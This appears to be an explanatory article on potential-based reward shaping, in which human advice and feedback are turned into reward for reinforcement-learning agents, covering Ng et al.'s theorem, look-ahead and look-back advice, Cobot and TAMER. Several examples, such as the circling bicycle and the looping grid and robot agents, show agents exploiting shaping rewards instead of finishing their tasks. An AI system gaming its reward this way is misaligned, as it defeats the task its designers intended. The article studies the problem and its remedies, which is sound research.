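# Human advice and feedback as potential-based reward shaping

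## Rewarded loops and the potential-based remedy of 1999

Potential-based reward shaping is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. It adds extra reward to guide the program without changing which behaviour is best for the task. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), by Ng, Harada and Russell, introduced the technique. Researchers have since tried to put live human guidance into the same form, so that a person watching a robot or a game-playing program can praise it, correct it or tell it what to do without accidentally teaching it a different task. This is difficult, and one method for doing it automatically, published in 2015, was found in 2020 to be flawed.

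### Rewards from the task and signals from people

At each step, the learning program, or agent, is in some state s (such as a square on a grid, or a particular lean and speed of a bicycle), takes an action a, arrives in a next state s′ and receives a reward. The environment reward is the reward that defines the task, as opposed to any reward a person adds. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay, so at γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 two steps away is worth 0.81 now. The return of a run is the sum of its discounted rewards. The states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and discount factor together make up a Markov decision process.

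A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action and following a given policy afterwards. An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats, and an agent that knew the optimal Q-values could act optimally by always picking the action with the largest Q-value. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, estimate Q-values from experience. After each step, they move the stored Q-value of the action just taken slightly towards the reward received plus γ times the Q-value of an action in the next state.

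This can take a very long time when reward is rare. An agent that earns 1 at a distant exit and 0 everywhere else has to stumble on the exit before it can learn anything. A person watching can usually tell much sooner whether the agent is doing well. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that this person doesn't need to know the solution, only to see what an action led to and judge whether it was the right one.

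Advice is the general term for any human signal meant to guide learning without redefining the task. In *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, Najar and Chetouani (2020) distinguish evaluative feedback, which marks what the agent just did as good or bad, from corrective feedback, which implies that the action was wrong and supplies a better one. A third kind, the contextual instruction, names a single action to take in the current situation. A person can give evaluative feedback with a button and all three kinds of advice with speech.

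A designer then has to decide where the signal enters the learning program. *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2024), summarising the same survey, lists four places: the reward, the value estimates, the policy, and the moment of decision. The reward is the simplest choice because nothing else in the program has to change. The designer turns each press of the button into a number, adds it to the environment reward, and runs Q-learning as before. But the algorithm then receives only the sum, so it maximises the hints along with the task reward.

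### The bicycle

The idea of giving extra reward for partial progress comes from animal training. The psychologist B. F. Skinner found that to train a rat to push a lever, one had to reward any movement toward the lever, as Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015) recount in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*. Skinner called this shaping, and in reinforcement learning the extra reward is called the shaping reward, F.

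In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to keep a simulated bicycle upright while riding it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point. It collected the reward on the part of each circle that brought it closer to the goal and lost nothing on the rest. The researchers noted that their reward function did in fact reward circling.

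*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, reduces the episode to a simple numerical example. Each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. A shaping bonus then adds 3 for each move in the right direction. A move forward now earns 2 and a move back earns −1, so going back and forth earns 1 each time, and enough repetitions earn more than the 100 for reaching the goal. This is a positive reward cycle, a sequence of actions that returns to its starting state with a net gain in reward.

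Harutyunyan and colleagues reproduced this problem on a 20 × 20 grid with the goal in the far corner. They gave a bonus of 1 for every move right or down, which is sensible advice because those moves lead to the goal. Over 50 runs of 100 episodes each, adding the bonus directly to the environment reward made the agent perform worse as training went on. This happened because the agent could collect more bonuses by looping than by reaching the goal. With their γ of 0.99, stepping right and left forever earns discounted bonuses totaling about 50, while the forty or so useful moves that finish the task earn about 33.

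Loops are the most visible problem that added reward can cause, but there are others. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of reward functions written by language models, notes that bonuses repeated at every step can favour longer episodes or a delayed finish. A bonus given once, at a milestone, cannot accumulate this way, but it can still change which route is best.

### Paying for the change in potential

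An obvious repair is to charge for moves in the wrong direction. But how much? Ng and colleagues gave an exact answer. Assign a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state, and pay the agent on each step

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares the potential to a topography over the states. The agent gains reward when it moves uphill and loses it when it moves downhill, and the factor γ makes these gains and losses balance after discounting.

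To see the balance, add up the shaping rewards along a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, discounting each:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and after N steps the sum telescopes to γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). If the run never ends, γ is below 1, and the potentials are bounded, then the first term goes to zero and the shaping total is −Φ(s₀), which the agent cannot affect because it cannot choose s₀. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) makes precise the resemblance to a conservative force field in physics, where the energy needed to get from one point to another does not depend on the path.

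Every policy that starts from a state s therefore loses the same amount, Φ(s), and for Q-values this means

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s),

where Q′ belongs to the shaped task. The subtracted term does not contain the action. All the actions available in s drop by the same amount, and the best one stays the best.

Klassen's slides reach this result by another route, which needs no sums over whole runs. The optimal Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation, which ties each value to the values one step later (E is the average over possible next states):

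Q\*(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q\*(s′, a′)].

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and inside the average add γΦ(s′) and take it away again:

Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q\*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

This is the first equation with R + F in place of R and Q\* − Φ in place of Q\*, so Q\* − Φ is the optimal Q-function of the shaped task. Shaping subtracts Φ from the Q-values of every other policy too, so a policy that is close to optimal in the shaped task is equally close in the original.

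This property is called policy invariance, meaning that adding the shaping reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. The guarantee holds even if Φ is a poor guide to which states are good. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this, since the model that supplies its potentials may misjudge states. The shaping reward must, however, keep the potential-based form. *TACO* (2026), a method for training agents that use software tools, rewards the change in a measure of correctness from before a tool call to after it, which is a difference of potentials with γ = 1. But it applies this signal to whole runs and rescales it across groups of runs, so it offers the theorem only as an argument for the method's soundness, not as an end-to-end guarantee.

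Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that the potential-based form is necessary when the designer knows nothing about the dynamics, that is, about which actions lead where. Suppose an added reward gave different totals along two routes from the same state. One could then construct a world in which the agent must choose between those two routes and the environment reward slightly favours the one with the smaller bonus, so that the bonus reverses the choice. Only potential-based rewards are safe in every such world, though a bonus of another form may do no harm in a particular one.

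Complete ignorance of the dynamics is an unrealistic assumption, since anyone who builds a grid task knows that the agent cannot jump from one corner to another. Jenner and colleagues showed that even when the designer has a good deal of such knowledge, potential-based shaping can still be the only kind of added reward that preserves the optimal policies under all the dynamics the designer has not ruled out. Their condition is roughly that, wherever a state has two possible successors, the designer cannot rule out that the agent is able to choose between them.

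### Where an episode stops

In practice, most training runs in episodes that end at a goal, a failure or a time limit. The leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) then does not vanish, and it depends on the final state. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a counterexample with a single decision. From a starting state with potential 0, one action ends the episode in a state with environment reward 0 and potential 1000, and the other ends it in a state with environment reward 100 and potential 10. The second action is optimal, but the shaped returns are 1000γ for the first and 100 + 10γ for the second, so shaping favors the first for every γ above 10/99, or about 0.1.

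The remedy is to set Φ to zero in whatever state an episode ends. If a time limit ends the episode in an ordinary state, that state has potential zero on that occasion and keeps its usual potential on others. Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the final step, but this fails because the total shaping reward can still differ between the two endings, depending on the potentials of the states just before them.

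The original proof avoids this problem because, in the discounted case, it lets the process continue forever. An agent that stays in a goal state g keeps receiving (γ − 1)Φ(g) at each step. The discounted sum of these rewards is −Φ(g), which cancels the potential the agent collected on arrival. A program that halts at the goal leaves out these later rewards, so the potential is not cancelled. Klassen's account of the 1999 paper includes a zero potential at the end state, but only for undiscounted tasks. Some later work tolerates a small remainder. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) sets the potential to zero at true endings, but at a time limit of 324 steps it only bounds the remainder by γ³²⁴ times the largest potential.

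### A person, two squares and a door

An agent moves along a path with two squares, S and M, and a door beyond M that ends the episode. It starts at S and can go to M, and from M it can go back to S or out through the door. A person gives +1 for the move from S to M, −0.5 for the move back, and +1 for the move from M to the door. This is reasonable teaching, with penalties a little milder than the rewards, but each round trip from S to M and back earns a total of +0.5. Later experiments with human trainers suggest that real feedback does produce such loops.

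With γ = 0.9, the rewards and their discounted totals are as follows, first for the person's signal added directly and then for two potentials.

| | Signal added directly | Φ(S) = 0, Φ(M) = 1, Φ(door) = 0 | Φ(S) = −2, Φ(M) = −1, Φ(door) = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S to M | +1 | +0.9 | +1.1 |
| M to S | −0.5 | −1 | −0.8 |
| M to door | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Looping for ever, from S | 2.89 | 0 | 2 |
| Finishing at once, from S | 1.9 | 0 | 2 |

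Under direct feedback, one lap is worth 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. Each further lap starts two steps later and is discounted by another factor of 0.81, so looping forever is worth 0.55 / 0.19, or about 2.89. Finishing is worth only 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, so the agent loops. An environment reward of 1 at the door raises the value of finishing to 2.8, which is still too low, but a reward above about 1.11 would be enough. The same human feedback can therefore be harmless in one task and keep the agent from finishing another, and the person giving it may not know which will happen.

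With the first potential, a lap gains 0.9 and then loses 1, which discounting reduces to 0.9. Looping and finishing therefore both have a total shaping reward of 0, and the choice between them depends on the environment reward. If the door gives a reward of 1, the original Q-values at M are 1 for leaving and 0.81 for going back. Shaping lowers both by Φ(M) = 1, to 0 and −0.19, so the gap between them stays at 0.19.

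The move through the door now earns −1 in shaping, even though the person praised it, because the terminal condition makes the agent give back the shaping reward it gained in reaching M. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, conclude more generally that the incentive to end in a goal state has to come from the environment reward, because potential-based shaping cannot create it.

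The minus sign can be avoided by lowering the potentials of S and M by 2, as in the last column. This adds 0.2 to every ordinary step and 2 to the final one, so the move to the door earns +1 again. Müller and Kudenko propose shifts of this kind. But the last step of any episode now gets the bonus, however the episode ends, so if M also had a trapdoor, falling through it would earn the same +1.

The last column also shows that a loop can earn reward under potential-based shaping, although the theorem is commonly described as ruling this out. Here each lap earns 1.1 − 0.72 = 0.38. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states more carefully that steps around a loop may well be rewarded, but that no policy can raise its shaped return by looping, since every other policy from the same start collects the same total shaping reward.

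### The cost of a poor potential

The potential-based form removes the incentive to loop, and it also keeps bad advice from changing which policy is optimal. Even if the potential peaks in a dead end, an agent that keeps exploring and uses a convergent algorithm will eventually learn an optimal policy. The theorem does not bound how long this takes.

Wiewiora's result explains why a fixed potential is safe and why a bad one can delay learning. Given the same experiences, an agent that receives shaping rewards from Φ makes the same updates to its table of Q-values as an agent that receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to every entry. The two also behave identically if they choose actions by the differences between Q-values in a state, as nearly all agents do. A fixed potential is therefore an initial guess that experience corrects, though correcting a bad guess may take a while. Wiewiora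 notes that when the agent must reach a goal, initial values that are too low can make the time to the first success exponential in the number of states and actions, whereas optimistic values keep it polynomial if the task is deterministic.

A good potential can speed up learning. Ng and colleagues tested one on a grid where each move went as intended 80% of the time. As a rough estimate of each state's value, they used minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and learning time fell. The ideal potential is the optimal value of each state, because the correct action then earns 0 and every wrong one earns less. Müller and Kudenko gave an agent this ideal potential on a 25 × 25 grid, and it still failed to converge within 100,000 training steps when all its Q-values started at 1, or at −1. If the initial values are too high, the agent has to try every action in every state before it can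 identify the correct one, and if they are too low, it settles on whichever mediocre action it tried first. An initial value of 0.01 solved the problem. I doubt this is just a tuning detail, because no advice about states can be better than the ideal potential.

Potential-based shaping can also penalize small steps in the right direction. When the potential is positive, a step earns a positive shaping reward only if it raises the potential by more than (1 − γ)/γ times its current value. At γ = 0.99 and a potential of 50, that threshold is about 0.5, and an agent that improves by less receives a penalty.

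Negative potentials have their own hazard, shown by the trapdoor in the last example. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* analyzes it in a navigation task with lava, where the potential is minus the distance to the goal, scaled to start at −1. Halfway to the goal, the best step forward earns at most 0.12 in shaping, while a step into the lava ends the episode and earns 0.5. Over a whole episode, dying and reaching the goal earn the same discounted shaping total, 1, so shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged. But an agent early in training has seen little beyond immediate rewards, which give it reason to try the lava.

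All these potentials came from somebody who knew the layout and could assign a number to each state. The person at the door supplied no such numbers and instead pressed a button to judge a move. Φ(s) depends only on the state, so the first step towards human advice in this form, in 2003, was to let the potential depend on the action as well.

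## Advice about actions written as potentials, 2003

A potential over states gives the same shaping reward to any two actions that lead from s to the same next state, even if the person watching would praise one and object to the other. To encourage "turn left here", a designer has to raise the potential of the states to the left. That requires knowing what those states are, and it also encourages the agent to enter them from every other direction.

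The mountain car, a standard test problem, shows that useful advice can be hard to express as a potential over states. An underpowered car sits in a valley and must reach a flag on a hill too steep to climb directly, so it has to back up the opposite slope first to gather momentum. In *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning*, Xiao, Ramasubramanian and colleagues (2019) gave the car a potential equal to its horizontal position plus 2, which favors states nearer the flag and so discourages backing up. A human coach would more likely tell the car to push in the direction it is already moving. The coach can give that advice without knowing the hill's shape, but it concerns an action. Some state potentials, such as the optimal values, would also work, but finding one takes more knowledge than the coach has.

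In *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2003), Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan let the potential depend on the action as well as the state. Φ(s, a) can then be high for turning left in state s and low for turning right. They proposed two ways to convert such a potential into shaping reward, look-ahead advice and look-back advice, and argued that the choice between them should depend on the potential's properties.

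### Look-ahead advice

Look-ahead advice keeps the 1999 formula and puts actions into it:

F(s, a, s′, a′) = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a),

where a′ is the action the agent takes in s′. The program can't compute this reward until the agent has made its next choice. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, point out that this is not a standard reward, which would depend only on s, a and s′. It suits Sarsa, which picks a′ before updating anyway.

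The shaping rewards along a run telescope as they do for a state potential, but the total is now −Φ(s₀, a₀), which depends on the first action as well as the first state. Under the same conditions as before, then, for any policy the agent follows afterwards,

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a).

The subtracted term now differs from action to action, and it is largest for the action the advice favours most. An agent that picks the largest Q′ is therefore comparing the wrong numbers. Since Q′ + Φ = Q, the agent has to add the potential back when it chooses, and take the action that maximises

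Q′(s, a) + Φ(s, a).

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, give the same rule.

Consider again the path with squares S and M and a door beyond M, with γ = 0.9 and an environment reward of 1 at the door. Someone advises the agent to leave by the door when it is at M, and the designer writes this as Φ(M, door) = 1, with 0 for every other pair. If the agent plays optimally in the original task after its first move, the values at M are:

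| Action at M | Q | Φ | Q′ = Q − Φ | Q′ + Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave by the door | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Go back to S | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Going by Q′ alone, the agent turns back, against both the advice and the task. With the potential added, it leaves.

Picking a maximum recovers one best action per state. But if two states look identical to the agent, the best policy may have to choose at random between actions, and Xiao and colleagues observe that the corrected maximum does not easily recover such a policy.

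### How approval turns into punishment

Forgetting to add the potential back is an easy mistake, because state potentials need no such step. Harutyunyan and colleagues describe what happens to an expert who wants to encourage action a in state s and sets Φ(s, a) = 1, with zero everywhere else. Without discounting, taking the approved action earns

F = Φ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = 0 − 1 = −1,

unless the next state and action happen to be the approved pair again. The person has said "good", and the learning algorithm has received a penalty for exactly the action the person meant. The matching +1 went to the step before, which brought the agent to s, and the −1 takes it back.

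The expert could try to fix the sign by raising the potentials of the pairs that follow. For a to earn +1, the next pair needs a potential of 2. If that pair should also earn +1, the one after it needs 3, and so on. To fill in these numbers by hand, the expert has to know where each action leads, which advice about actions was supposed to make unnecessary.

When the agent does add the potential back, the penalty does little harm. Suppose the Q′-values start at 0 and the learning rate, the fraction of each error that an update corrects, is 0.1. The approved action starts with a score of 0 + 1 = 1. After one reward of −1, its Q′-value falls to −0.1 and its score to 0.9, so the agent still prefers it to an untried action with a score of 0.

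An experiment by Harutyunyan and colleagues may show the effect of the uncorrected error. The task was to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 10,000 steps, and the advice was worth 0.1 whenever the agent pushed the cart towards the side the pole was leaning. In one variant, which they describe as closest to look-ahead advice, they set the potential equal to this advice. With γ = 0.8, the agent kept the pole up for 80 steps on average over the last tenth of training, compared with 5,115 for an agent with no advice. With γ = 0.99, the same variant averaged 8,618 steps.

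Their description of the variant gives the shaping reward but mentions no correction when the agent chooses an action. Without one, the agent undervalues every good push by 0.1. If the penalty for letting the pole fall is 1, a fall ten steps away counts for only about 0.11 at γ = 0.8, barely more than that 0.1, but for 0.90 at γ = 0.99. That would account for the collapse at the lower discount factor. If so, the 80-step result reflects the missing correction and is weak evidence about look-ahead advice that includes it.

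### Look-back advice

Look-back advice compares the current pair with the previous one:

F = Φ(s_t, a_t) − γ⁻¹Φ(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}).

The program can compute this reward as soon as the agent acts, without waiting for the next choice. The reward also has the sign the adviser would expect. If the previous action had a potential of 0 and the agent takes an approved action with a potential of 1, the program adds 1 immediately and subtracts 1/γ one step later.

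If the run continues forever, the discounted shaping rewards from step t onwards cancel except for −γ⁻¹Φ(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}). This term depends only on the previous step, so the choice at step t cannot change it. It seems to follow that the agent can pick the action with the largest learned value without any correction.

But this argument concerns the rewards along complete runs, and Harutyunyan and colleagues credit the 2003 paper with a theoretical framework for look-ahead advice, not for look-back. A small example shows why the missing proof matters. Suppose two actions in state X both lead to state Y. The person approves of one, which has a potential of 1. The other has a potential of 0 but yields 0.1 more environment reward, so the advice is wrong. After the approved action, look-back advice adds 1 at X and subtracts 1/γ at Y, which discounts to 1. The two cancel, so the unapproved action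 is correctly ahead by 0.1 over the whole run.

Q-learning and Sarsa, however, store one value for each action in Y, however the agent got there. The penalty at Y is therefore averaged over all arrivals instead of counting against the action that caused it. When the agent updates its values at X, both actions lead to the same stored value at Y, so the approved action keeps its +1 and stays ahead by 0.9 however long training lasts. With plain one-step updates, then, look-back advice can change which policy the agent learns. The agent can avoid this by treating its previous state and action as part of its current state, or by learning from complete returns.

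Xiao and colleagues later used both kinds of advice in an actor-critic, where the actor stores the policy and the critic estimates how good each state is. For look-ahead advice, they add Φ(s, a) back when updating the actor. For look-back advice, they proved that adding back the expected previous potential makes no difference on average, so they left it out. They wrote out the proof of their convergence theorem for look-ahead advice and remarked that the look-back case is similar. But their critic estimates values only for states, so the problem at X arises there too.

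Look-back advice did best in the experiments. The first experiment used a 10 × 10 grid with a puddle across one row. The agent had to jump over the puddle, and each attempt had a 20% chance of success. The reward was 1000 at the goal and −0.05 for each action. The state potential was higher on the far side of the puddle, and the action potential favoured moves towards the goal. To make the comparison fair, the action potentials in each state had to average to the state potential. An agent with look-back advice converged on the goal after about 25 episodes, compared with 125 without advice. The state potential helped slightly. Look-ahead advice gave a faster start but took about as long overall as no advice.

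In the mountain car task, the action potential was 1 for pushing in the direction of motion and 0 otherwise. The car learned to reach the flag in one of ten runs without advice, two of ten with the state potential, four of ten with look-ahead advice and all ten with look-back advice.

Xiao and colleagues suggest that look-ahead advice suffers because it depends on an estimate of a future action, and that estimate may be poor. The example with X and Y suggests another possible reason. A single push changes the car's position and speed only slightly, so the next state gives the critic little information about whether the last push was approved, and the critic cannot account for it properly. Some of the approval then works like ordinary added reward, which helps when the advice is good, as it was in both tasks. Neither experiment tried bad advice, so the results show that look-back advice can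 speed up learning but not that it leaves the best policy unchanged.

### Advice as a starting opinion

What does look-ahead advice do to an agent that uses it correctly? Write the score used for choosing as Q̃ = Q′ + Φ. After each step, Sarsa moves Q′(s, a) by a fraction of the error

r + γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) + γQ′(s′, a′) − Q′(s, a),

where r is the environment reward. Collecting the terms turns this into

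r + γQ̃(s′, a′) − Q̃(s, a),

which is the ordinary Sarsa error for Q̃, with no shaping reward in it. Because Φ is fixed, every change in Q′ is an equal change in Q̃. If Q′ starts at zero, the advised agent therefore behaves exactly like an agent that has never received a shaping reward and whose Q-values simply started at Φ(s, a).

Wiewiora proved the corresponding equivalence for state potentials by induction over the updates of two Q-learning agents. The result extends to Sarsa and to versions of both algorithms with eligibility traces, which spread each update over recently visited states. For tasks with a manageable number of states, Wiewiora advised setting the initial Q-values instead of using shaping rewards.

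Besides the same experiences, the two agents need the same learning rate and, with a state potential, a choice rule that depends only on differences between Q-values. Suitable rules include ε-greedy, which picks the highest-valued action except for a small fraction ε of random moves, and softmax, which gives higher-valued actions a higher probability. A rule that chose actions in direct proportion to their Q-values would not qualify. With look-ahead advice, the agent adds Φ back before choosing, so it already compares the same numbers as the initialised agent.

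*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls these conditions "unrealistically strict". That seems too harsh for the requirement of identical experience. Two agents that have learned the same things choose their next actions with the same probabilities, so if they start out together, they will see the same things on average.

The need for a table is the more serious restriction. In a neural network, one update changes the values of many states, and Xiao and colleagues warn that the equivalence may then fail because the network's learning depends on where it starts. Setting a network's initial outputs to match a person's advice is also much harder than filling in a table. Wiewiora expected shaping to remain useful in continuous problems because the potential can use details of the state that the agent's representation omits.

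Where the equivalence holds, advice that a person gives once, before training, acts as initial Q-values, which experience then overwrites. With a learning rate of 0.05, each update to a Q-value removes 5% of what remains of its initial value, so half is gone after about 14 updates and 99% after about 90. Some of the advice lasts longer, because each update also uses the next state-action pair's value, which may still contain advice. A potential much smaller than the differences between the task's Q-values will do little more than break ties early on, while a very large one can dominate the agent's choices for a long time.

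Mistaken praise fades faster than mistaken criticism. The agent keeps choosing an action the person overrates and soon corrects its estimate, but it avoids an action the person underrates and learns about it only through random exploration. With four actions and an ε of 0.1, an ε-greedy agent tries a given disfavoured action about once in every 40 visits to the state, so those 14 updates take around 560 visits. When a fixed potential has to come from an unreliable adviser, overrating actions is therefore safer than underrating them.

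The same view explains why some agents don't benefit from look-ahead advice. REINFORCE, a method that adjusts a policy using the complete return at the end of each episode, keeps no table of estimates that advice could initialize. Xiao and colleagues show that adding the potential back to its returns makes REINFORCE learn exactly as it would without advice. Leaving the potential out would bias the policy.

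Advice fixed before training also differs from feedback given by pressing a button, because the person pressing it reacts to what the agent does and may change their mind. In *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, Devlin and Kudenko (2012) proved that once potentials change during learning, no choice of initial Q-values can reproduce their effect. Before researchers used changing potentials for human advice, they fitted a model to people's button presses, and one use of its predictions was as Φ(s, a).

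## Adding a learned model of human approval to environment reward, 2001 to 2012

The first systems that learned from live human feedback used it directly as reward, without a potential function or a model of the person giving it.

### Human signals as plain reward

Cobot was a program that appeared as a character in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues described its training in *Cobot* (2001). Every few minutes, the program chose one of nine actions, such as proposing a topic, introducing two users, starting a word game or staying silent. Any user could type "reward" or "punish", and verbs such as "hug" and "spank" counted as weaker rewards and punishments. Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users.

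Cobot had no environment reward, so its users' feedback defined the whole task and could not distort another one. The average reward per step fell over the five months, even though Cobot was learning what its most active users wanted. One user gave feedback 594 times, mostly in favour of a word game called a roll call, and the policy learned for that user chose roll calls with probability 0.99. As Cobot came to behave as this user wished, the user gave feedback less often. When a satisfied user stops giving feedback, an algorithm that counts silence as zero records a loss of reward.

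In Thomaz and Breazeal's (2006) system, human signals could distort the task reward. According to *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009), a person gave reward signals to a Q-learning agent in a virtual kitchen, and the agent maximised the discounted sum of the person's signal and the environment reward. In Thomaz and Breazeal's user study, people also used the signal to encourage what they wanted the agent to do next, so some of the reward went to actions they weren't judging.

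Tenorio-Gonzalez, Morales and Villaseñor-Pineda (2010) used the same kind of sum for a robot trained by voice, and called it "dynamic reward shaping". A speech recogniser picks out words from a fixed vocabulary. Some words, such as "left" and "up", command a movement, while words of judgement each have a number: +50 for "excellent", +10 for "good", −10 for "bad" and −50 for "terrible", with +100 for telling the robot that it has reached the goal. The program adds the number to the environment reward at the moment the person speaks. *Human Interaction for Effective Reinforcement Learning*, by León, Tenorio and Morales, also sets out the scheme and applies it to a robot arm, with the same values for the words.

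Despite the name, this formula is not potential-based, because the robot keeps the +10 for "good" when it leaves the praised position and can earn another +10 by coming back. In the robot arm task, the environment reward was 100 at the goal, −10 for leaving the working area and −1 for any other step. Suppose the arm is two moves from the goal, γ is 0.99, and the person says "good" whenever it moves closer and nothing when it moves away. Going back and forth forever gives a discounted return of about 402, while finishing at once gives about 207, including the extra 100 for the spoken confirmation.

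León and colleagues saw that persistent praise for certain states could create new goals, but they listed this among the uses of feedback. This is useful to someone who wants to change the task halfway through, but policy invariance rules it out. The problem did not show up in their pick-and-place experiment, where feedback combined with demonstrations and simulated practice shortened learning over 12 repetitions. They expected users to give plenty of feedback at first and only occasional suggestions later.

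### Approval as a label

Knox and Stone argued that approval is a different kind of signal from reward. Environment reward often arrives long after the action that earned it, so an algorithm has to work out which of many earlier actions deserve credit. A person watching already has some idea of where an action will lead and can judge its long-term effects by pressing a button within a second or so, so an algorithm that added up future approval would repeat work the person has already done.

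Their framework, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), therefore treats each press as a label on a recent action. It learns a model of human reinforcement, Ĥ(s, a), which predicts the approval that action a would get in state s. This is supervised learning, the fitting of a function to labelled examples. In the simplest version, Ĥ is a weighted sum of numerical features of the state and action. When a signal h arrives, the program computes the error

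h − Ĥ(s, a)

and moves each weight by a small step in proportion to the error and to that weight's feature. If no signal arrives, the weights stay as they are, since the person may be distracted or simply content. The agent then takes the action with the largest Ĥ, and it ignores the environment reward entirely.

In the earlier example of the path and the door, the person gave +1 for moving from S to M, −0.5 for moving back and +1 for leaving by the door. An agent that maximised the discounted sum of these signals looped for ever. A TAMER agent instead treats approval as a label for each action and considers only the predicted approval of its next action, so praise on later laps doesn't affect its choice. At M it compares +1 for the door with −0.5 for going back, and leaves. It would still loop if the person rated going back above leaving, so the method depends on people ranking actions correctly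 within each state.

Labelling is harder when the person's response is delayed. In the mountain car task, the agent acts about every 0.15 seconds, and a person needs at least 0.2 seconds to react. Knox and Stone assumed that each press referred to one action between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier, with every moment in that window equally likely. An action's credit is the share of the window that falls within its time step. If a press comes at the end of a step, the latest action gets no credit, the one before it gets 0.25, and the two before that get 0.375 each. The program averages the features of these actions, weighted by credit, and updates Ĥ as if the press had labelled the average. This spreads the label across neighbouring actions, but it avoids giving full credit to an action the person had not yet seen.

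The agent always takes the action it expects the trainer to approve of most, so exploration comes from the trainer's feedback. Each time the trainer objects to an action, that action's predicted approval falls, until a different action has the highest prediction and the agent tries it instead. This works only if the trainer recognises the mistakes and knows that something better is available.

Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris, and by the third game their agents averaged about 66 lines per game. The best algorithms without a trainer cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game, but only after thousands of games. Nineteen people trained agents on the mountain car task. TAMER outperformed Sarsa(λ), a version of Sarsa with eligibility traces, for the first five episodes. After that, a Sarsa(λ) agent tuned for performance over 20 episodes did about as well. The obvious next step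 was to combine human approval, which gave a fast start, with environment reward, which gave room to improve.

### Eight combinations

Knox and Stone (2010) tested eight ways of doing so in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*. After the person had finished giving feedback, each agent received a fixed Ĥ and learned from environment reward with Sarsa(λ). In the table, β is a weight that shrinks during learning and c is a constant. The names of methods 1, 4, 6 and 7 come from Knox and Stone's later work.

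| Method | How the agent uses Ĥ | Built-in fading |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reward shaping | R′ = R + β·Ĥ(s, a) | Yes |
| 2. Extra feature | Adds Ĥ(s, a) to the features from which it computes Q | No |
| 3. Initial Q-values | Trains Q to match c·Ĥ(s, a) before learning starts | No |
| 4. Q augmentation | Q′ = Q + c·Ĥ(s, a), when choosing and when updating | No |
| 5. Extra action | Adds the option "do whatever has the largest Ĥ" | No |
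| 6. Action biasing | Chooses the action that maximises Q + β·Ĥ(s, a), but updates Q as usual | Yes |
| 7. Control sharing | With probability p, takes the action with the largest Ĥ; otherwise chooses as usual | Yes |
| 8. State potential | R′ = R + c·(φ(s_t) − φ(s_{t−1})), where φ(s) is the largest Ĥ(s, a) in s | No |

In methods 1, 6 and 7, the program multiplied β or p by 0.98 at the end of every episode. This halved the influence of Ĥ in about 34 episodes and left 13% of it after 100. Less than 0.04% remained by the last 100 of 500 episodes, so differences between these agents and plain Sarsa(λ) in those episodes reflect what the agents had learned earlier with the model's help.

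The task was mountain car, with a reward of −1 for every step before the goal. Knox and Stone used models from two of their 19 trainers, the best one and one near the middle. They ran each method at least 30 times for 500 episodes and tried four to six powers of ten as its weight. They reported the weight that gave the most total reward over the run.

The starting Q-values strongly affected the results. Plain Sarsa(λ) did best when they started at 0, which is optimistic because every step gives a reward of −1 and the true values are negative. But optimistic starting values work against advice. Each time the agent follows the advice, the Q-value of the approved action drops towards its true level, while the untried actions stay at 0. The agent has to try those actions to learn that they are worse. Knox and Stone therefore repeated the experiments with Q-values starting near −120, roughly the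 total reward for a long trip under a good policy. An approved action that belongs to a good policy then rises in value when the agent tries it. Nearly every combination did better from this lower start. Knox and Stone compared these results with those of plain Sarsa(λ) starting at 0, where it did best.

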